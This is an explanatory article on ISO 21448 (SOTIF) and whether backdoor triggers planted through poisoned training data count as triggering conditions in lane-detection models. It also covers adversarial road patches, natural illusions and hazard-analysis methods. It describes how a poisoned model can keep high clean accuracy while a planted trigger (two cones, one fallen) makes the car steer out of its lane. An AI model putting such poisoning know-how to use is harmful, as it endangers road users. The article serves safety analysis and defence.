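# SOTIF triggering conditions and backdoor triggers in lane-detection models

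## Lane detection, triggers and the safety standard

Lane detection finds the boundaries of traffic lanes in images from a car's front camera. Driver-assistance systems use these boundaries to warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, to steer the car back, or to keep it continuously in the middle. A lane detector can work as designed and still return the wrong lines, for instance when a long shadow falls along the road. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers dangers of this kind. Developers who follow it look for the road conditions that make a fault-free system behave dangerously. Security researchers have shown that someone who tampers with a model's training data can choose such a condition in advance.

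### What a lane detector takes in and returns

A lane-detection model takes an image and outputs a list of lane boundaries, each a set of points in that image. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, write this as M(s) = [l₁, …, lₙ], where M is the model, s is the image and each boundary lᵢ is a set {p₁, …, pₘ}. To train the model, developers collect road images on which annotators have marked the true boundaries, then adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average difference between its predictions and the annotations. The model learns whatever visual patterns best predict the annotations, because the procedure contains no definition of a lane line. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on which images the developers collected and who marked them.

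*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) sorts lane-detection models into four families. Segmentation models classify every pixel as lane line or background, and a later step joins the lane pixels into curves. Row-wise models pick the position in each image row where a given line most probably lies, which saves much computation. Curve-fitting models return the coefficients of a polynomial or similar curve. They can run on smartphone-class hardware but are biased towards straight lines, because most lines in the training data are straight. Anchor-based models start from a set of straight candidate lines and predict the real line's sideways offset from each. *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) lists the same four families. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,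 2026) adds keypoint models, which find scattered points on the markings and then group them into lines.

### From a wrong line to a wrong steering angle

Automated lane centring is a Level 2 function, in which the car steers itself and the driver supervises. Sato and Chen describe the chain from camera to steering wheel using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. The lane detector processes 20 camera frames a second. Software converts the detected lines to a top-down view of the road and averages the left and right lines to find the middle of the lane. openpilot's model also predicted a driving path, which the system blended with the middle line. A controller then simulates the next moments of driving and computes the steering angle that best keeps the car on the desired path. The last stage sends 100 steering commands a second, five for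 every steering decision, and limits how far the angle may change.

As an example of an error that matters, Sato and Chen describe a detector that misses the left line of the car's own lane and returns the far line of the neighbouring lane instead. If both lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the average of the two returned lines lies 1.8 metres too far left, exactly on the real lane marking. The controller works correctly and steers for the marking. The camera has moved left by the next frame, and if the detector repeats its mistake, the car keeps going. The cap on steering changes slows the drift without correcting it, and all of this happens without any part of the system breaking down.

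Errors in lane detection can become dangerous within a second. Sato and Chen simulated lane centring at speeds above 30 miles per hour with one model from each of the four families. On clean roads, the largest deviation from the lane centre within one second was about 0.2 metres for all four models. With a hostile pattern on the road surface, it rose to between 0.38 and 0.72 metres, depending on the model. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side.

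### The usual accuracy score

Researchers mostly grade lane detectors with a score from the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, a 2017 contest. The scorer samples a set H of rows in the image and checks, in each row, whether the predicted point lies within 20 pixels of the true one. Accuracy is the share of rows that pass:

accuracy = (Σ tpᵢ) / |H|, where tpᵢ is 1 if the point in row i is within 20 pixels and 0 otherwise.

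A predicted line counts as correct if its accuracy exceeds 0.85. The F1 score, calculated from these line counts, balances the share of predicted lines that are correct against the share of true lines that the model found.

Sato and Chen found no justification for either threshold. Twenty pixels correspond to a short distance near the bumper and a much longer one far down the road. Every point has the same weight, although the near points matter more for steering. Errors on a neighbouring lane's far line also count as much as errors on the car's own lane. In their tests on clean roads, a segmentation model called SCNN had an accuracy of 0.93 and a curve-fitting model called PolyLaneNet 0.78, but the two kept the car about equally close to the lane centre (0.21 and 0.20 metres). With the hostile pattern on the road, SCNN was still more accurate, at 0.68 against 0.59, but the car drifted further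 than it did with PolyLaneNet.

They also report a clear negative correlation between accuracy and deviation on clean roads, and present it as evidence that the accuracy score is misleading. That reading is doubtful, because less deviation is better and a useful score should correlate negatively with it. Their results on attacked roads are stronger evidence. The correlation there is between −0.27 and 0.08 across the four models, so accuracy gives very little indication of how far the car will drift in the scenes where drift is the concern.

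### One bend, three kinds of trigger

Picture a two-lane road that bends to the right on a sunny afternoon. On most days the detector traces the bend correctly.

A natural trigger is an unintended feature of the scene that reliably makes the model fail. For example, a crash barrier may cast a long thin shadow across the lane, and the detector may return lane points along it. Zhang and colleagues call such features environmental illusions, and their examples include reflections and tyre marks. They distinguish these illusions from bad weather and motion blur, which degrade the whole image. An illusion is local and often shaped like a lane line, and the rest of the image stays clear.

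Two traffic cones sit close together on the adjacent lane near the boundary, one upright and one on its side, and the lane detector reports a bend to the left. Months earlier, someone who supplied or annotated the training data had added images of this pair of cones with the lanes marked wrongly. The cones are a planted trigger, and anyone who knows about it can activate it with two real cones. Han and colleagues designed this trigger to look ordinary at the roadside and almost never occur by chance, and they found no instance of it when they searched common traffic datasets. However, a lorry that clips a row of cones at roadworks could still produce the pattern without an attacker.

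In the adversarial example, there are no cones and the training data was clean. The attacker computes a pattern that exploits weaknesses the trained model already has, and lays it on the road before the bend. Sato and Chen simulated this type of attack with patches 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, beginning 7 metres ahead of the car, which they refined over 200 rounds of optimisation.

The three cases look much the same to the driver, who sees a mark or an object on the road as the car steers wrongly. They differ in whether and when someone tampered with anything. This happened before training in the cone case, at the time of use in the patch case, and not at all in the shadow case.

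Han and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that identifies lane boundaries correctly on any clean image but gets them wrong on an image containing a planted trigger. The attack depends on both properties, because developers would retrain or discard a model that also failed on clean images in testing. High accuracy on clean test images is therefore no evidence against a backdoor, since a competent attacker aims for it. The two properties do not prove tampering either. An untampered model behaves in much the same way if it handles ordinary roads well but fails whenever a barrier casts its shadow across the lane.

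### Three standards for three sources of danger

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance, and a triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that makes it lead to hazardous behaviour. The older ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, and an overview table in ISO 21448 assigns to it any attack that exploits a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. The same table assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms and effects of the vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448. Under this division, a dead camera belongs to ISO 26262,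 the barrier's shadow to ISO 21448 and the patch on the road to ISO/SAE 21434. The cones are harder to place because an attack created the weakness, but the car is left with an AI-based algorithm that performs badly in certain surroundings.

### How many cars still rely on a lane detector

In 2022 Sato and Chen could describe a separate lane detector feeding a separate controller as the industry standard, but the most capable systems no longer work this way. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces a shift towards end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images into driving actions with no hand-written steps between. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. In January 2026 it also stopped fitting Autosteer, its basic lane-centring function, to new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, so buyers there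 who want lane keeping must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). The version of openpilot whose controller Sato and Chen used steered by lane lines. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current model as having a component that outputs the planned path directly. Mercedes-Benz will begin building the British company Wayve's end-to-end driver into production cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026), though the companies named no models.

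Painted lines still matter a great deal in cheaper cars and in the law. The European Union requires lane-keeping systems in all new cars and vans, a rule that took full effect on 7 July 2024, according to EUbusiness. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), a system travelling at between 65 and 130 km/h must warn the driver by the time a tyre has crossed a visible marking by 0.3 metres. This requirement applies on straight, flat, dry roads with markings in good condition and no fog. The system need not work where there are no markings, because the technology of the time depended on detecting them. The regulation does not prescribe a particular kind of model, but some part of every new European car has to locate the lines.

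By the end of 2025, more than 230 million vehicles had been built with technology from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, according to Larkin (2026), in *Mobileye to Supply Cloud-Enhanced ADAS for Select Future Stellantis Vehicles*. The company plans to offer lane keeping on unmarked roads, with help from crowdsourced map data, in certain Stellantis models starting in 2027. This also suggests that most lane keeping on the road today still needs markings, since working without them is a selling point for next year.

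Figures from China give weaker support for the same conclusion. In the first half of 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars there had Level 2 assistance and 34.2% had navigation assist, which follows a route as well as a lane, according to Internet Info Agency's *L2 ADAS Penetration in Beijing New Cars Hits 77.5% in H1 2026* (2026). So roughly half of the Level 2 cars had only the simpler functions, where a separate lane detector is more likely. However, these figures count features and don't directly show which software the cars use.

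Some cars use both designs. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end system with a separate, safety-certified one for perception and planning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA, the end-to-end system does the core driving while a classical safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. End-to-end models have probably taken over steering in the leading products, while lane detectors remain in basic assistance and in functions the law requires. But end-to-end models can be misled too. When Zhang and colleagues presented environmental illusions to openpilot and a language-guided driving model in simulation, both made wrong decisions that led to accidents. A model that outputs only a path may also be harder to check, because engineers have no lane points to compare with the ground truth.

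A carmaker whose lane detector might contain a planted trigger faces two questions about SOTIF. The first is whether the wording of ISO 21448 covers the two cones as a triggering condition, even though an attacker created the weakness and another standard covers attacks. The second, which would remain even if the wording were clear, is whether the analysis, simulation and test driving that engineers carry out under ISO 21448 would ever put those two cones, in that position, in front of the camera.

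## What ISO 21448 counts as a triggering condition

Three parts of ISO 21448 determine whether the two cones count as a triggering condition: its definitions, its scope statement and its table of which standard deals with which danger. The cones easily fit the definitions. The scope statement is harder to apply because it excludes cybersecurity threats without defining them.

### From the cones to an injury

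The standard treats an accident as a chain of causes. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which makes the car behave hazardously. This behaviour creates a hazard, which may lead to harm.

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, and a scene is a snapshot of the car's environment, including the weather, light, road layout and any objects. The definition does not depend on who put an object there or why. In ISO's example, a car is on a highway when its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, while the functional insufficiency is the braking system's inaccurate perception or its algorithm's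 misclassification.

The functional insufficiency may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign the developers left out. It may also be a performance insufficiency, a "limitation of the technical capability" such as a sensor's short range. If the specification of a lane detector requires it to work at roadworks and the model fails beside two cones, the insufficiency is one of performance. If the specification never mentions roadworks, there may be both. Either kind can be unknown at a given point in the car's life and still count. Under ISO 21448, engineers call a weakness or a trigger "potential" while they only suspect it.

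ISO 21448 distinguishes the lane detector's errors from the car's behaviour. When the cones activate the weakness in the model, the wrong lane points it produces are an "output insufficiency". The hazardous behaviour is the car then steering left. If the wrong points are enough to cause this on their own, the model has a single-point functional insufficiency. If another component also has to fail, such as a check against a map, the insufficiency is multiple-point.

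ISO 21448 does not define hazardous behaviour separately, and developers have to decide how large an error is hazardous. In a lane-keeping example, it suggests comparing the swerve from an unwanted steering intervention with the effect of a side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. By that criterion, a planted trigger that moved the car a few centimetres would probably not produce hazardous behaviour, while one that took it across the lane marking probably would.

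ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". ISO took this definition from ISO 26262, the standard for faults, and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" because a hazard under ISO 21448 does not require a malfunction. The definition of harm also comes from ISO 26262 and, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), covers only physical injury or damage to people, so a car that scrapes an empty barrier has done no harm in this sense.

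A hazard leads to harm only if there is something to hit and nobody regains control in time. In a Level 2 car, regaining control is the driver's job, which adds a second branch to the model. ISO calls a driver's inattention indirect misuse because it doesn't cause the wrong steering but makes it harder to correct. A driver-monitoring camera may also have an insufficiency, with its own triggering condition. For someone to be hurt at the bend, the cones might have to coincide with a driver looking at a phone and low sun that prevents the camera from detecting this.

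### What the scope leaves out

ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the situation, where that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It is meant especially for emergency interventions and for driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, so lane centring clearly belongs. The ISO scope statement then lists what the standard does not apply to:

- faults that the ISO 26262 series covers
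- cybersecurity threats
- hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam
- electric shock, fire and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality directly causes them
- "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

"Cybersecurity threat" is not among the standard's 34 defined terms. The published exclusion is also broader than the one in the 2021 draft, which covered "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". Under the draft wording, there was room to argue that corrupting annotations at a labelling company was not excluded, because it is an attack on a dataset, perhaps years before there is a vehicle with vulnerabilities to exploit. The published wording leaves much less room for that argument.

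The definition of feature abuse, by contrast, has narrowed. In the 2019 specification that preceded the standard, ISO used the term for any intentional alteration to the system's operation, which might have included poisoning. The 2021 draft tied it to the system's intended use and gave the example of a driver who fools a hands-on-wheel sensor with a fake hand. The 2022 edition kept the link to intended use. Someone who tampers with training data isn't using the car, so this exclusion now has little bearing on the cones.

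The rules on misuse don't add a further exclusion. ISO defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls within the standard and can even be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a town. Deliberately altering the system doesn't count as misuse, and neither does using it with the intention to cause harm, so poisoning is not misuse. That leaves open whether a backdoor trigger is a triggering condition, because a triggering condition, such as the barrier's shadow, doesn't have to involve misuse.

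### Which standard covers which cause

The overview table in ISO 21448 sorts the causes of hazardous events by whether they lie in the system or outside it. These are the rows that matter for the cones:

| Where the cause lies | Cause | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| In the system | Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 series |
| In the system | Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
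| In the system | Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Outside it | Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Outside it | Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 series and others |

The table assigns ordinary surroundings to ISO 21448 and attacks to another standard, although people sometimes suspect that SOTIF triggering conditions are only adversarial. The row on AI-based algorithms was added after the 2021 draft. It arguably adds nothing in substance, because an insufficiency of an AI algorithm is already a functional insufficiency, but it makes clear that SOTIF covers a badly trained lane detector.

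The poisoned lane detector could go in any of the last three rows.

### An attack, an AI insufficiency or the surroundings

**The failure is an attack if it is judged by its origin.** The best argument for this comes from ISO 21448's list of exclusions, because a standard that excludes a cause normally excludes its consequences too. The standard would not apply to a crash caused by a broken chip just because the chip broke in the rain. If poisoning is a cybersecurity threat, then the swerve it causes at the cones is a security problem too.

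The table supports this less well than the scope does. Its row on attacks covers vehicle vulnerabilities and is listed under external factors, whereas a planted trigger is already inside the model when the customer collects the car. An attacker who later sets out the cones does fit the row, because they exploit a vehicle's weakness from outside.

**The failure is an AI insufficiency if judged by the state of the model.** The car's lane detector can't trace the lane in certain circumstances, and the definition of a performance insufficiency does not specify how the limitation arose. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly places the problem in performance limitations "within the trained model itself" and names a lack of suitable training data as one possible cause. Images with deliberately wrong annotations are clearly unsuitable training data.

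"Limitation" seems to cover the extra association a poisoned model has learned, as well as things a model lacks, like range or computing power. ISO's braking example supports this reading because it treats a misclassification as an insufficiency. Like a poisoned model, a clean model that takes shadows for lane lines has learned an association it shouldn't have.

A better objection is that a poisoned model is faulty and so belongs under ISO 26262. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it keeps them in ISO 21448 because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers departures from it caused by faults. A check for broken hardware or software bugs would find nothing wrong with the poisoned lane detector, because its code runs as written.

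Two cones stand near the lane boundary, and the car steers away from its lane. The cones meet the definition of a triggering condition because they are objects in a scene and they initiate the reaction. But they only partly explain the failure. A car with a clean model would presumably pass the same cones without trouble, so something must also be wrong inside the car.

In the hazard model of ISO 21448, a condition in the scenario combines with an insufficiency in the system. The cones can be the triggering condition, and the poisoned model can have the insufficiency. The definitions therefore support including this case even though it involves an attack, but the standard's scope supports excluding it for that reason.

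On balance, the wording of ISO 21448 seems to divide the problem between security and SOTIF. It leaves ISO/SAE 21434 to cover who might tamper with the training data and how to stop them. Once the weakness is in the finished model, it meets the definition of a functional insufficiency, and the cones meet the definition of a triggering condition. Another reading is possible, because a carmaker that knew its data had been poisoned could defend handing the whole problem to its security team. But a carmaker that doesn't know this has only the model and what it observes on the road as evidence.

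Engineers can still use these methods on attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applied the SOTIF improvement cycle to cars with compromised sensors. In that cycle, engineers identify hazardous scenarios and modify the function to deal with them. The paper argued that the concept of performance limitation helps identify which parts of a system fail under attack and which stay safe. The researchers chose to apply the cycle to attacks, so their work doesn't show that the standard requires it.

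### The same model without an attacker

Suppose nobody tampered with the training data. An annotator who is paid by the image is labelling photographs from roadworks where the lane bends left around a pair of cones, one upright and one fallen. To save time, the annotator pastes the same left-bending lines onto every image that shows such a pair, including those where the lane runs straight. If these images and annotations match the ones an attacker would have supplied, the same training run produces the same model.

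There is no cybersecurity threat in this case, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The model has a functional insufficiency, and the cones are a triggering condition. Classifying by origin alone would put two identical models under different standards because their annotators had different intentions. An engineer who sees the car swerve in a test can't determine those intentions from the model. The sensible course is to treat the cones as a triggering condition immediately and investigate the cause afterwards, with the security team if there are signs of tampering.

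Careless labelling is also the kind of error the standard's guidance on machine learning is meant to catch. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists this guidance, Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", among the main documents on AI for the car industry. Annex D is informative, so it offers advice but sets no requirements. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annex describes the need to analyse the "off-line training process", meaning the training done before the model goes into a car. It also reports that developers following the standard should look for potential insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in the measurement data used for it.

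The 2019 specification described what such an analysis might involve. Developers collect data from test tracks, simulation and ordinary roads. People annotate the data, usually by hand, and someone checks the annotations. After training the model, developers test it on the training data against pass/fail criteria. ISO warned that this may not be enough, because the model might have learned "coincidental correlations" instead of the essential features. It therefore suggested also testing the model on a separately collected and annotated database.

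A link between two cones and a left bend is a coincidental correlation in this sense, whether haste or malice caused it. A second, correctly annotated database would reveal the link if it contained the cones, but Han and colleagues found no instance of their trigger in the common traffic datasets they searched.

The 2019 text also recommended a process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA), a method from manufacturing. A team lists what could go wrong at each step of a process, rates each possible failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to decide what to fix first. ISO's list of issues to examine included the coverage and diversity of the annotation and of the annotation check. But the stated aim was to reduce "unintended bias or distortion in the collected data", and the 2019 guidance on training doesn't mention sabotage, which is intended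 distortion.

Schmitt and colleagues, of the autonomous-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, built a full PFMEA for machine learning because they found that existing standards required rigour without prescribing techniques. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. They address security at the data-import step, where they describe a breach that exposes sensitive data and causes ethical and legal problems. Their remedies, which include encryption, access controls and audit logs, are also meant to keep the training data trustworthy, so they would make some kinds of poisoning harder, but they would do little against an annotator with legitimate access.

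Sabotage is also hard to rate. A team can use past checks to roughly estimate how often annotators make careless mistakes, but it is unlikely to have a similar record for sabotage, and a low guess would push poisoning to the bottom of the list. A PFMEA can still help by accident, since a good check of annotations doesn't depend on why they are wrong.

### When the wind sets the trigger

Suppose the model was poisoned, but the attacker is no longer involved. A road crew places two upright cones near the lane boundary, and the wind later knocks one over. The cones now match the trigger, so the next car using the model steers left.

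Weather and passive objects are part of the vehicle's surroundings, which the table lists under ISO 21448. ISO gives a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead of a car as an example of an event in a scenario, and a cone falling over differs mainly in size. No one is attacking the car or exploiting a vulnerability at the time, so it would be odd to call the gust a cybersecurity threat.

The fallen cone meets the standard's definition of a triggering condition, whoever is to blame for the model. Someone who classifies by origin can object that the wind only set off what an attacker had prepared. This has some force, because without the poisoning the vehicle would not have swerved, and the security team would want to know about it. But the objection concerns the model's insufficiency, which the standard defines separately from the triggering condition.

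The two are even easier to separate in the reverse case, where the weakness came from careless labelling and a stranger who discovers it sets out cones to make cars swerve. The stranger's act is an attack, but the weakness was an ordinary functional insufficiency from the start. It would make little sense for it to stop being one when somebody exploits it.

So the case for exclusion is strongest when an attacker both poisoned the data and placed the cones, and it disappears when no attacker was involved in either the weakness or the trigger. In the mixed cases, the carmaker has both a SOTIF problem and a security problem, and the cones may go untested if the SOTIF and security teams each assume that the other is dealing with them.

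### A new edition is under way

ISO has begun work on a second edition of the standard, which will replace the current one. It marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025, according to the ISO life-cycle record. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives the same day as the start of work. A later ISO record shows that study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026.

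The scope published with the project for the new edition is the same as in 2022 and still excludes cybersecurity threats. This is only weak evidence about the final text, because a project at this stage may carry over the old scope, and ISO changed the security exclusion in the 2022 edition late, between the 2021 draft and publication. That draft went out to vote in January 2021, and the standard was published 17 months later. The new edition has not yet reached the draft vote, so carmakers will probably be working with the 2022 wording until at least 2028.

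## How engineers look for triggering conditions in a lane-keeping system

A carmaker that treats the two cones as a triggering condition still has to find them. ISO 21448 sets out a cycle for this. Engineers specify the function, identify the hazards it could create and search for conditions that could cause them. They then change the design, test it and repeat the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable.

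### Known and unknown scenarios

The cycle sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas, shown here with examples for a lane detector:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1: fresh paint on a dry, straight road | Area 2: worn paint that the detector often misses |
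| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4: an odd pattern of tar seams that the detector happens to ignore | Area 3: the two cones, if only the attacker knows about them |

When engineers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. An effective countermeasure then moves it to area 1. Engineers don't search for scenarios in area 4, because the car already handles them safely.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, interviewed industry experts about this process for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The experts agreed that developers are unlikely to clear area 3 completely. Any scenarios left in it are part of the remaining risk when the car goes on sale.

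### Specifying the function and its hazards

Under Clause 5 of the standard, engineers write down what the function does, which sensors and algorithms it uses, what its known limits are and where it has to work (its operational design domain). In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) give an example domain for a group of functions that includes lane centring. It covers German motorways with asphalt or concrete surfaces, no pedestrians or bicycles, temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, wind below force 8 and speeds up to 130 km/h.

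This domain has no limit on the condition of the lane markings. Conrad and Schildbach analysed a trajectory planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and assumed that it always receives an accurate map of the lanes. This division of work is reasonable, but it means their analysis can't reveal the danger of a wrong lane line. Another team has to analyse the lane detector and check whether the planner's assumption holds.

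A lane detector is also hard to specify. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report the view that the only way to fully specify a perception system is to define its training set. If so, poisoned data corrupts the closest thing the detector has to a full specification, and an engineer who compares the trained model with that data may find no discrepancy.

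Under Clause 6, engineers identify what the car might do wrong and leave the causes for later. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) suggests applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. A lane-centring car might not steer in a bend, or might steer too much or too little. The engineers then estimate how badly each hazard could injure someone and how easily people could avoid the harm, and they set criteria for acceptable risk. If a hazard would injure nobody (severity class S0) or is easy to control (controllability class C0), they can stop analysing it.

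Becker and colleagues carried out this step for a generic Level 3 highway system, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. They identified four hazards:

- the car leaves its lane or the road
- it changes into an occupied or obstructed lane
- it fails to complete a lane change and drives between lanes
- it interferes with a more important safety system, such as stability control.

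They used US crash data from 2015 to judge severity where they could, and relied on their own judgement elsewhere. They also assumed that the driver would not be paying attention, so they did not exclude any hazard as easy to control.

### Where to look for causes

The search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions comes under Clause 7. ISO recommends several methods, which differ mainly in what the engineers start from:

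| Method | Starting material | What it might produce for a lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | The written specification | Cases that nobody specified, such as temporary yellow lines beside the old white ones |
| Analysis of the operational design domain | The roads, weather and speeds the function must handle | Combinations near the limits, such as the tightest permitted bend in low sun |
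| Analysis of sensors and algorithms | Their known limitations | Conditions that exceed a limit, such as glare |
| Analysis of the system architecture | A diagram of the components and their connections | Errors that nothing downstream catches, such as a wrong line with no map to check it against |
| Analysis of common triggering conditions | General lists of scenario factors | Familiar suspects, such as snow and skid marks |
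| Field experience | Accident reports and lessons from earlier systems | Conditions that have already caused trouble |

Most of these methods work best for conditions that resemble something the engineers have already seen or written down, which is fairly clear from the factor lists. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a database of conditions from Annex C of ISO 21448 and a standard from the British body BSI. The database is arranged as a tree, in which environmental conditions branch into weather, then snow, then light, medium and heavy snow. At first the researchers added only one condition at a time to a scenario, so that they could tell what had caused a hazard. Testing one condition at a time works for heavy snow, but a planted trigger can be a combination, such as two cones, one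 of which has fallen over.

Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables from the 2019 version of the standard, an earlier classification of operational design domains and the codes in a US database of fatal crashes. They divided the variables into four groups:

- 31 describe lasting features of a region's roads, such as the road class.
- 45 describe lasting local features, such as curves and bridges.
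- 84 describe temporary conditions of normal driving, such as rain.
- 50 describe unusual events, such as a swaying trailer or an animal in the road.

The crash codes were especially useful for identifying bad behaviour by other road users. They are probably less useful for identifying scenes that confuse a camera but not a person, because the database covers decades of crashes, most involving human drivers.

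Cones have a single entry among the 84 temporary conditions, with no details about how many there are, how they are arranged or whether they are upright. Becker and colleagues meant the list to stimulate brainstorming and expected it to grow, so treating it as a complete checklist would be unfair.

### Starting from an unsafe command

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the other end of the causal chain. It treats the driving system as a controller and looks for "unsafe control actions", which are commands that could create a hazard in some context. Failing to give a necessary command counts too. Becker and colleagues applied it in these steps:

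1. They listed the losses to prevent, which were types of crash such as driving off the road or sideswiping another car.
2. They listed the controller's commands. In lane centring, the command is to move the car sideways in a direction δ, which may be left or right.
3. They listed the relevant contexts. The direction δ may point towards or away from the lane centre, and there are four possibilities for steering commands from other systems, which gives eight combinations.
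4. They checked each combination against six guide words, which cover problems such as a command that the car executes too late. For this one command, that makes 48 cases to judge.
5. They used a logical procedure to merge cases that amounted to the same thing.
6. They looked for possible causes of each unsafe command, in the system's components and in the list of scenario variables.

One of the resulting unsafe commands moves the car away from the lane centre while it is following a lane. This is what happens at the cones, and engineers can identify this command without knowing about them. But in the last step, they have to think of the cause themselves. The causes that Becker and colleagues found include software that places a lane line in the neighbouring lane, and skid marks or traces of old markings that the software wrongly detects as lane lines.

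STPA also has practical limits. Conrad and Schildbach doubted that all the triggering conditions proposed in an earlier STPA study of lane keeping met the standard's definition. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that STPA describes interactions between a system and its surroundings but doesn't measure how strong they are.

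### What the US analysis found

Becker and colleagues list 81 "triggering events", the 2019 specification's term for triggering conditions. Of these, 59 concern the system's limits and 22 concern the driver or the controls. They worked by analysis alone, without simulation or road tests, and present the results as examples.

By a generous count, 16 of the 59 system events involve lane markings. The camera may miss markings that are faint, covered, hidden by another vehicle, or hard to see because of shadows and reflections. The lane model, which turns camera data into lane boundaries, may mistake skid marks for lines or treat an exit ramp as a continuation of the lane. Without clear markings, the system may follow a vehicle that is leaving the lane. These entries list plausible problems but don't measure how far shadows or road cracks shift the detected lines.

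None of the 81 events concerns poisoned or badly labelled training data, or a person who wants the system to fail. Becker and colleagues mention training data only when they give its "quality and completeness" as an example of an algorithm's limitations. The experts they interviewed also left out deliberate abuse, as the standard does.

The type of software they had in mind may partly explain the gap on training data. Their examples of lane-model errors come from edge detection and the Hough transform, classical techniques that find lines with rules written by programmers and so have no training data to poison. An analysis of a neural network might well have produced other entries.

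In an appendix, however, Becker and colleagues match each triggering event with the scenario variables that could cause it. They mark cones as a possible direct cause of two errors in the lane model: placing the lane lines outside the current lane, and being slow to correct a wrong line. The first error is the failure at the bend, so an engineer working from this appendix would have a reason to test the detector near cones without suspecting an attack. But the obvious test would use a row of upright cones, and the entry gives no reason to include one lying on its side.

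Becker and colleagues also ran into this problem of detail. One example in the 2019 specification is broad (road conditions that cause false radar echoes), while another is narrow (heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors). Broad entries cover more situations but leave the details to whoever designs the tests, whereas narrow entries are more useful to a tester but almost endless in number. A planted trigger is a particularly bad case because the broad condition may be harmless and only a specific detail dangerous.

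### Using data to find what the experts missed

Adee and colleagues, mostly at Bosch, developed a way to find triggering conditions missing from the experts' list. They tried it on a lidar system that detects vehicles, but the method could also work for lane detectors.

Two experts supplied a first list of causes, which became a Bayesian network: a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow, for instance, runs from occlusion (something blocking the view) to missed vehicles. Recorded data then determines the probabilities. The probability of a result x, given causes u, is its share of the recorded cases:

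θ(x|u) = M[u, x] / M[u]

M[u] is the number of cases with those causes, and M[u, x] is the number of those cases that also had the result. If the lidar missed 20 of 1,000 fully visible vehicles, the probability of such a miss in the network would be 0.02.

Adee and colleagues then applied the network to separate test data. For each case they calculated a p-value, which is roughly the share of training cases whose results were at least as improbable under the network. A low p-value marks a surprising case, one the network does not explain well. Because isolated surprises are to be expected, they flagged a scene with N cases only if more than αN of them were surprising, where α is a threshold they chose. With α at 0.05, a scene with 20 vehicles would be flagged if more than one was surprising.

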